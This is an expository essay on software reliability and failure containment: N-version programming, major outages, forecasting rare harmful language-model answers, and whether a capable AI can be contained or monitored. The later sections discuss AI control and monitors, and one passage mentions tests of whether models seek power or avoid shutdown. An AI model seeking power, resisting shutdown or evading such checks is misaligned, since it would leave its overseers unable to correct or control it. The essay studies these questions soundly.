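An observer who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but that reason has to supply nearly all the confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failing must more or less believe this before starting. A good record for the method used to write the program also adds little confidence. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, their formula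 gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed again.

Testers normally repair the faults they find, which helps, but with diminishing returns. Faults that frequently cause failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely do. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the tester has to run the program for a long time again to be confident that it has not. Evidence collected before an update therefore does not fully carry over to the new version.

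Faster computers have eased part of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that engineers can now simulate far more operation. Confidence then depends on whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also reject the idea, which some readers took from the earlier paper, that one fixed limit applies to all software. A protection system with a few lines of code is much easier to check than an air traffic control network.

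All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble actual use. Ariane 4's flight record was evidence about how the guidance software behaved on Ariane 4, but no matter how long that record had been, it would not have covered a rocket that gained horizontal speed faster.

### Would separately written programs fail separately?

If identical backups share their faults, an engineer could have several teams write the program separately and use the majority result, a method called N-version programming. With three versions, two correct answers override a wrong one. As with other redundant safeguards, the appeal is that independent failures rarely coincide. If each of the three versions fails independently on one input in a million, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, a rate far too low for testers to confirm directly.

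Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The problem came from an aerospace company. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

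The versions were good. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, two or more versions failed together, and on two cases eight of them did. The failure rates of the individual versions imply that independence would have produced only about 127 such cases. Knight and Leveson measured the gap with a $z$ statistic, the number of standard deviations between the observed count and the expected one:

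$$z = \frac{K - nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of joint failures (1,255), $n$ is the number of cases (one million), and $P$ is the chance of a joint failure on one case if the versions are independent. The result was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The students didn't need to copy from each other to make the same mistakes, because they were all working on the same problem.

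Even programmers who make different mistakes can produce programs that fail together, if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose $\theta$ is the chance that a newly written program gets a particular input wrong. For two programs written independently, the chance that both fail on a random input is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the chance that both programs would fail if their failures were independent, and the second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that no program fails on 99 inputs in 100, and that each program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on the hundredth. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million, but they both fail on one in 10,000.

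Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used classroom programmers, a casual development process and too little testing. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates, and that none of the UCLA experiments had tested whether versions failed independently. They also pointed to a NASA project in which teams at four universities wrote 20 versions by a method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed those programs, which included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

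This is Knight and Leveson's own account of the dispute, but the NASA result is a good answer to the claim that their method was to blame. They also concluded less than some critics implied, only that independence did not hold for their problem. They did not say that several versions are useless, and their figures suggest that voting helped a good deal. A single version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and a group of three on about 4 in 100,000, some 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one input in a million. The programs were all short, at most about 1,000 lines, so the experiment does not show how large the benefit would be for a big system.

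A second program can also be useful just for detecting trouble. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and if the results differed, the signals turned red. A train can wait at a red light while somebody investigates, but Ariane 5 could not stop 30 seconds into its flight.

More testing would not easily justify the assumption that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a tester could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. The tester might then wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

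Cost used to limit interest in N-version programming. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026), people have started experimenting with many versions of a program now that AI models can write them cheaply. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the 27 that students wrote for Knight and Leveson's experiment, because they all depend on the same training. A similar experiment could measure how many mistakes they share.

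### Forecasting rare failures in AI models

The same statistics apply to AI models, with uses in place of hours. If a model gives no harmful answer in 10,000 tests, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that allows up to about 300 harmful answers daily. The true number may be zero, but 10,000 tests cannot show that. Lowering that limit to one a day would take about three million tests without a failure.

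A tester can get more out of each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model, the type of AI model behind chatbots, chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. Most of them work at the AI company Anthropic. Their method has three steps:

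1. For each test question, estimate the chance that the model gives the unwanted answer. The tester can ask the question many times, or calculate the chance of one particular answer directly from the model.
2. Keep the ten questions with the highest chances, since most of the risk often comes from the worst questions.
3. Fit a curve to those ten and extend it to a much larger number of questions.

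The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for things like the highest flood in a century. If $p(n)$ is the chance of the unwanted answer for the worst question one would expect among $n$, the method assumes that

$$-\log p(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$. In an invented example, the worst of 100 questions has a one-in-a-million chance, $10^{-6}$, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the formula says it will shrink by a third with every further factor of ten. The worst of 10,000 questions should then have a chance of $10^{-2.67}$, about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A small test in which nothing went wrong would have given warning of a failure that a large number of users could find.

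Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they give false reassurance.

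The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, which is larger than one might expect from the 72 per cent figure. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. But most of the probabilities were very small, so even a large relative error was small in absolute terms. In a smaller trial with real sampled answers, the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. In 75 per cent of cases there, the method correctly predicted when the worst question would succeed more often than not.

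Jones and colleagues also tested the forecasting method on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off. They varied the instructions that gave the model a role, such as sales or medical assistant. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but the researchers warn that a model's choice between two given options may not match what it does in a more open situation.

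For a developer, this improves on counting failures and finding none. But it depends on the test questions coming from the same source as those the model will later receive, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't. Attackers change their approach when a request fails, and users find new purposes for a model as it becomes more capable. Drawing test questions from records of past use or a small public trial would bring the tests closer to real use, but would not cover uses that begin later. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, whereas the most popular models answer billions a day.

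Testers can instead search for the failure directly, by adjusting the question or retraining the model until the unwanted behaviour appears. According to Jones and colleagues, this can turn up cases too rare to matter in practice, or miss important ones because the testers looked in the wrong place.

Both approaches need somebody to define the unwanted behaviour first. For the dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues had a specific answer or keyword to look for in each case. They could estimate the earlier formula's $f_i$ for a listed harm without waiting for it to happen, but the forecasts contain no information about $f_u$, the frequency of unlisted harms.

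## How does a small fault spread through a connected system, and what stops it?

The earlier formula for expected harm uses one figure, $d_i$, for the damage from each type of accident. In a connected system that figure can vary enormously, because a failed part may bring down others, which may bring down others in turn, a process engineers call a cascade.

The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process, which works like a family tree. If each failure causes on average $R$ further failures, the first one causes $R$, those cause $R^2$, and so on. As long as $R$ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

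$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*, apply the model to blackouts. They assume that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean $R$, which is reasonable when a failure could cause any of a great many others, each with a low probability. The chance that the first failure causes no others is then $e^{-R}$.

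| $R$ | Expected number of failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

The expected total rises twentyfold down the table, but the share of faults that stop at once hardly changes. An operator who sees mostly small faults would struggle to tell these systems apart, because the difference lies in a few very large cascades. If $R$ is above 1, a cascade may still die out by chance, but otherwise it grows until no parts are left to fail. With $R = 1.1$, about 18 per cent of first failures would set off a cascade that keeps growing in this way.

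*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) mentions a conjecture that power grids drift towards $R = 1$ on their own, though nobody has shown clearly how. One plausible reason is that spare capacity looks wasteful in a year without failures.

Qi and colleagues estimated $R$ from simulated blackouts on a standard test network. Their estimate was closer to 1 when they counted several kinds of failure together, such as broken lines and disconnected customers, than when they counted each kind alone. An analyst who tracks only one kind can therefore underestimate the danger.

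The model leaves out the layout of the network, the physics and anything the operators do. It also treats $R$ as fixed, although the remaining parts often have to take on a failed part's load. If ten servers each run at 80 per cent of capacity, losing one raises the load on the rest to 89 per cent, and losing two raises it to 100 per cent. Losing a third would raise it to 114 per cent, so the remaining seven would be likely to fail too. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) accounts for this by making the number of further failures depend on how much load the failed part was carrying.

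### One server out of eight

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than \$460 million because a technician had missed one of its eight order-routing servers when installing new trading software, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator.

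The new software reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. Its engineers meant to delete the old code during the update, so they expected the flag to have only its new meaning, but on the eighth server it still started Power Peg.

Power Peg divided a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A counter had once stopped it when the customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with \$3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold \$3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The trades also moved prices for everybody else. In 37 stocks, the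 price changed by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

Knight put unmatched trades into an account with a \$2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders. The two unwanted positions add up to \$6.65 billion, or about \$2.5 million a second over the roughly 45 minutes before Knight stopped the orders. At that average pace, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. The firm's monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing, and the technology team looked for the cause while the orders continued. The team removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started on those as well.

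Knight had also lost nearly \$7.5 million the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm changed that desk's system but did not ask what would stop a faulty order from any of its systems. In terms of the earlier formula, it dealt with one listed accident but did not change $p_u$, the chance that an unlisted one gets past the barriers. Knight agreed to pay \$12 million to settle the regulator's case, the first under a 2010 rule on automatic trading limits, according to the SEC (2013).

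### One file for every customer

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent its Windows customers a file with new rules for detecting attacks. One rule required a 21st input, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. The software read past the end of the list of inputs, which crashed Windows.

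CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the company expected the file to work. Its automatic checker compared the new rules with a definition that also listed 21 inputs. Earlier tests had used a wildcard for the last input, meaning any value would do, so the software never had to read it. Several earlier files had worked on customers' machines for the same reason, just as Ariane 4 had flown without creating the conditions that would trigger its software's fault.

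CrowdStrike's own distribution system delivered the fault directly to each computer. No computer passed it to another, so the branching model fits this case badly, and it is closer to a common-cause failure. Each machine crashed the next time Windows notified the software of a certain type of communication between programs. More than 8 million Windows systems kept restarting and crashing, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the file and were unaffected.

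CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97 per cent of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, a level within normal weekly variation.

### Ninety seconds in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), ENTSO-E's briefing on the panel's findings, calls the blackout the first in Europe caused by overvoltage.

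In Spain the voltage was too high. Grid operators mostly prepare for a different problem, too little generation, which slows the generators and lowers the frequency of the current. Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the lines and the equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and a lightly loaded line raises it.

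Several events led to the collapse. In the half hour before it, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes what happened next. From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less and the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57 a protection system disconnected a transformer near Granada, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation.

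Every plant that disconnected took away more absorption, so the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected. The next big loss, of 727 megawatts, came 19 seconds after the first, and another 928 megawatts disconnected within about two seconds. Some plants tripped at voltages that the rules required them to withstand. By 12:33:19 the generators in Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and the last link to France opened at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the loss at Granada. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal lost 5,900. Their combined loss was about twelve times the 2,500 megawatts of generation whose loss had set off the collapse. More than 50 million people had no electricity.

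The automatic defences cut off customers to reduce demand. This helps when there is too little generation, but it does not lower a high voltage and can raise it further, because lightly loaded lines tend to push voltage up. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that its network's defences had worked as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. Grids normally have to survive the loss of any one major part, a requirement known as the N-1 criterion, and Red Eléctrica argued that the combination of so many factors went beyond it.

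That description fits the whole sequence, but some of the weaknesses were visible in the rulebook. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, which left almost no margin. The panel also found that the root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 grid incident in south-east Europe.

The panel's account of the order of events is incomplete in places. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that some plant owners had no fault recordings and that some clocks were not synchronized closely enough.

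### A race between two updates

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, programs in its Northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of AWS's own services rely on. The database's entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), where programs look up internet addresses, had become empty.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to the automatic system that updates the addresses. AWS ran three independent copies of the program that applies new address plans. It did this for resilience, but the accident could not have happened with a single copy. Each copy checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one in use. One copy was unusually slow, and while it worked, a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy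 then overwrote the new plan with its own old one, and the second copy deleted that old plan too.

The fault then spread to other services in stages (the times are Pacific time):

1. At 11:48 p.m. DynamoDB became unreachable. Virtual machines that were already running carried on, but the system that starts new ones depended on the database. It began to lose its leases, the records that let it use each physical server.
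2. At 2:25 a.m. engineers had restored the addresses, and the system began renewing its leases. There were so many that attempts expired before they were complete and went back into the queue. AWS had no set procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that managed the leases.
3. By 5:28 the leases were back, but a backlog delayed the network settings of new virtual machines. An automatic health check tested machines that did not yet have their settings, got no proper answer, and took working equipment out of service.
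4. The changing results overloaded the health check itself, which triggered an automatic switch that removed still more capacity. Engineers turned the switch off at 9:36. AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 p.m.

The address was missing for 2 hours and 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the outage. AWS found the original cause within 50 minutes, but by then services had built up queues that remained after it was fixed. AWS's summary lists the affected services in detail but doesn't give the number of customers affected or estimate their losses.

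### Cutting the connections

A circuit breaker in a house opens a switch when the current passes a set value. Programmers use the same name for code that stops sending requests to a service after a set number fail, waits, and then cautiously tries again. A capital limit that blocked a broker's orders would work similarly. Each of these devices responds to one measured quantity, so it can act before anyone has diagnosed the fault. Knight's engineers could have installed such a limit without foreseeing that someone would miss a server during an update.

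The drawback is that a breaker may disconnect something that works and leave its load to the rest. In Spain, the overvoltage protection on each plant protected that plant's equipment but made the overvoltage worse for the others. The health check at AWS also removed working machines. AWS plans to cap how much capacity its load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, can lose when health checks fail. The cap would keep some broken equipment in service for longer, but that seems reasonable when the alternative is to remove nearly everything.

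Limiting incoming work, as AWS did with the leases, is a milder form of disconnection. Each expired attempt had led to another, adding more work to the queue. With less new work coming in, the servers could finish a lease before it expired. Meanwhile, customers received a "request limit exceeded" error.

Grid operators can split a network into separate sections, called islands. When Spain and Portugal lost synchronisation with the rest of the continental grid, automatic protection disconnected the lines to France. A small area of south-western France had a brief disturbance, but there was no noticeable disturbance in the rest of Europe. However, an island has to match supply to demand at every moment, and it can't import power to cover a shortfall. Red Eléctrica described the connection with France as crucial to the recovery, so having fewer links might protect a grid from faults in neighbouring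 grids but make it slower to restart after a blackout.

Software designers can do something similar with cells, which are separate copies of a service that each handle some of the customers and share as little as possible. With ten equal cells, a fault that stays inside one reaches a tenth of the customers. But each cell needs its own spare capacity. Suppose a service receives an average of 10,000 independent requests a second. That number typically varies by about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, and a cautious engineer might keep room for three times that, or 300 extra requests. If ten cells receive 1,000 requests each, the number in each cell varies by about 32, so each needs room for about 95 extra requests, or 950 in all instead of 300. AWS used a single address plan for the whole region because it made capacity much simpler to manage.

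AWS's regions are large cells, and the separation between them mostly contained the failure. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Virginia lagged. But for about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, a data analysis service, could not run queries in any region, because a defect made Redshift check their identities in Virginia.

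A company can also limit the damage from a bad update by sending each update to a few machines first, called canaries, and then to successively larger groups. CrowdStrike adopted this for its detection rules after the accident, with a waiting period between groups. If the first group is 0.1 per cent of 8 million computers, it contains 8,000. If a faulty file crashes those immediately and the company notices before sending it further, the rest never receive it. With three more groups and an hour's wait before each, however, most customers get protection against a new attack three hours later, and some attackers will strike during the delay.

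Staged release works only if the first group encounters the fault. Knight installed its software in stages, a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the fault did not appear because the trading programme that used the flag did not start until 1 August. Waiting an hour would not have exposed the Patriot's timing error either, because the error became serious only after many hours of running.

The usual remedy for a faulty update is rollback, a return to the previous version. It is quick and, like a breaker, needs no diagnosis, but it is safe only if the previous version still works with the rest of the system. In July, Knight's servers ran the old software safely. By 1 August, customers' orders carried the reused flag, so rolling back increased the number of faulty servers from one to eight. To keep rollback safe, a company has to test the old software with the new inputs or block those inputs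 when it rolls back. Either takes time that seems wasted when the update works.

### When the repair needs the broken part

The crashed Windows machines were hard to repair over a network because CrowdStrike's software loads early in start-up, and a computer that keeps crashing may not stay up long enough to download a correction. At AWS, engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before the wider recovery could go ahead, and they did this with temporary fixes by 1:15 a.m. Customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate users because a system that supplied account details was sending it invalid responses. The site's designers had planned only for that system to stop responding.

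Most power stations need electricity to start, so grid operators keep some black-start units, which can start without it. Attempts to rebuild Spain's grid using these units failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, according to Power Magazine, and those areas then had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. Voice communications also failed at power plants and local distribution companies, although the main grid operators kept theirs. Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day.

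ENTSO-E's panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and at least 24 hours of backup communications that do not depend on public networks. AWS is building tests for lease recovery, which had no procedure. These remedies follow from asking which tools a repair crew would use during a failure and whether each would still work.

### Faster than a decision

Suppose a fault doubles every second. After $t$ seconds the newest generation contains $2^t$ failures, so a device that acts in two seconds faces four, while a person who acts in twenty faces about a million. If each failure causes fewer than one more on average ($R < 1$), the cascade will probably die out without intervention, and the delay matters much less. At Knight the harm grew steadily rather than multiplying, and each minute spent on diagnosis added about \$10 million to the eventual losses.

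Spain had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, which might have held the voltage down, but only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the voltage dipped during the power swings. An operator had to decide to reconnect each reactor and then switch it by hand, and there was no time to do so. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and it recommends automatic control of the reactors. More inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to a change of speed, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

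A barrier that waits for a human decision cannot stop a fault that spreads in seconds. People can decide beforehand, by setting the voltage at which a reactor connects or the loss at which trading stops, but they then have to choose the number without knowing the circumstances. The automatic switch at AWS shows how that can go wrong. It followed its settings and removed working equipment for hours, until engineers who could see what was happening turned it off. They had time because that stage of the outage was slow.

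The rules for classifying European grid incidents are also written for slower events. High voltage counts as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds, according to a section of the panel's report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (gruizlegal, 2026). In Spain the voltage was more than 10 per cent too high for 16 seconds, so the overvoltage that blacked out two countries did not count as a violation.

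## Can a running program be kept within limits without predicting what it will do?

A circuit breaker works the same way whatever the appliances behind it are doing. Some writers doubt that people could limit a very capable program this way. Haider, for example, defines complete control over an AI system as full predictability of its actions plus total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that nobody can achieve it. This definition makes prediction part of control, but a breaker limits current without predicting it. The argument that such a program's actions can't be fully predicted is still strong, and it rests on a theorem from the 1930s.

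### Questions that no program can answer about every program

Some programs finish, and others, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number, run forever. The halting problem is to find a general procedure that determines whether any program will eventually stop on a given input. Running the program answers the question if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop a minute later or never.

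Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure, H, existed, someone could use it to write a second program, G. G would take a program's text and use H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. G would then run forever if H's answer was "stops", and stop if it was "runs forever". H's answer would therefore be wrong when G was given its own text, so H cannot be right about every program. A procedure may still be right about nearly every program that anyone would want to run.

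In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result about stopping to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for all programs, whether they have such a property. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples whether a program ever outputs the letter X and whether an AI agent ever takes an action outside an allowed set. The theorem does not apply to properties of the program's text, such as its number of lines, which can be counted.

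*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reprints the short proof. It starts with a property that a program with no output lacks, and some program $q$ that has it. For any program $T$, we can write a new program that first runs $T$ and then, if $T$ stops, behaves like $q$. The new program has the property if and only if $T$ stops, so a procedure for detecting the property would also solve the halting problem.

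### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any person. They divide containment into two tasks. One is to decide whether running a program on a given input would harm people. The other is to block the program if it would and let it run if it would not. The second task depends on the first, which they show to be impossible in general:

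1. Suppose there is a program called Harm. Given any program and its input, it always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and ask whether $T$ stops on $I$. $T$ runs in isolation, so it cannot harm anyone itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two lines. The first runs $T$ on $I$. The second does something that certainly harms people.
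4. The computer reaches the second line only if $T$ stops. HaltHarm is therefore harmful if $T$ stops and harmless if it does not.
5. Give HaltHarm to Harm for checking. The result reveals whether $T$ stops.
6. This would work for every $T$ and $I$, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

The argument works without anyone running HaltHarm, because Harm only has to examine it. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent system could run any program, on data as complex as the state of the world. Related arguments still appear. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a paper on AI alignment, uses Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI model will behave unpredictably.

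*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a less abstract example, in which a gatekeeper decides which of an AI assistant's programs may run. One program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below $4 \times 10^{18}$, but nobody has proved the conjecture, and until somebody does, no gatekeeper can certify that the program will leave the safe shut.

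### What the proof leaves open

A guard standing next to the safe has a much easier job, because the guard can stop the program from opening the door without knowing anything about prime numbers. Similarly, someone who can block the second line of HaltHarm can let the first line run indefinitely without learning whether $T$ stops. The harmful act in the proof is easy to block because it is a single labelled instruction. Real harm is seldom labelled, but that difficulty has nothing to do with the halting problem.

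The proof also depends on a strict definition of containment, which requires the controller to let every harmless program run. A more cautious controller could refuse any program it cannot prove harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions, but say that even in the best case people must accept a small error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They do not consider that a cautious checker can limit its errors to refusing harmless programs. The eBPF verifier, for example, checks extension programs before they run in an operating system's kernel. It admits only those it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones.

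Rules that keep out unsafe programs also refuse some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle measured how many, using very small model programs. The crudest rule admits a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. This rule admitted 72 per cent of the safe programs with three internal states, but only 47 per cent of those with five. A cleverer rule would admit more safe programs, but never all of them. For any reliable list of rules, Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program, about as long as the list, that the list refuses.

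*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, objects that engineers only need to judge the program they are building, not arbitrary programs, and that they can write it so that it is easy to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated something like this. They wrote that mathematical checking works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a system meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER replies that engineers could design even a very capable system not to run arbitrary programs inside itself. People can in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but this alone does not make their behaviour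 unpredictable.

CSER has the stronger logical argument, because a system that can run any program need not run the ones whose behavior can't be predicted. Its proposal fits current AI agents less well, since many of them write and run their own programs. Anyone relying on advance checks would have to check every program the agent wrote.

That might be less of a problem for ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6 per cent performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, an 8-step trial run missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones and a 32-step run missed 0.2 per cent. A 128-step run caught every unsafe program of any length. These counts exclude programs whose behaviour he could not establish. Short random programs are a poor guide to software written for a purpose, but the result suggests that programs like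 the Goldbach one are rare unless somebody sets out to write them.

Undecidability played no part in the software failures at Dhahran, Knight Capital and CrowdStrike or on Ariane 5. CSER concedes that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody predicts in practice. For most designers, such consequences are a more pressing problem than undecidability.

### Programs that have to stop

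Melo and colleagues accept the theorem and propose building AI systems that always stop, so that the theorem does not apply to them. A basic neural network already stops on every input, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic each time. If the input has $L$ bits, someone could in principle try all $2^L$ inputs and judge each output. But even a tiny network that takes black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has $2^{784}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{236}$, which is too many to test.

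Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each of the network's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a standard harmless one. This keeps rejected outputs from leaving the system, however the network arrived at them. They think the main difficulty is writing the judge. The judge can't check an output until the network finishes, which is one reason they want a guarantee that it will.

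Loops can remove that guarantee. A language model writes until it produces an end marker, which might never happen, so developers stop it after a fixed number of steps. An AI agent calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter for the whole system, or a penalty for continuing that grows over time. The counter seems safer because it does not depend on how the system weighs penalties against rewards.

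As Melo and colleagues say, a system that always stops is not necessarily safe. Always stopping only makes it possible, in principle, to check whether the system is safe. The system may also do its damage before it stops. Ariane 5 was lost in under a minute, well within any reasonable time limit.

A time limit does not make the checking quick either. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program must run for roughly the whole time limit on some of them. The proof resembles Turing's. A program runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, which it can do whenever the checker finishes with time to spare. In the worst case, checking a program in advance is no faster than running it in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where a guard can block the forbidden operation if the program attempts it.

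Real computers have limited memory, so the halting problem is solvable for them in principle. If a program has $m$ bits of memory and receives no new input, it has at most $2^m$ different states, so if it is still running after that many steps, it must be repeating itself. With only 100 bits there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ states, and a checker that went through a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish.

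### What a monitor can enforce

A run-time monitor watches a system as it runs and blocks actions that would break a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees each step a program is about to take, knows nothing about later steps, and can stop the program. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing the program does later can undo it.

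One of his examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file, which might keep it from leaking the contents. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet. It lets every message through until the program reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. Enforcing the rule doesn't require knowing why the program read the file or what the message says.

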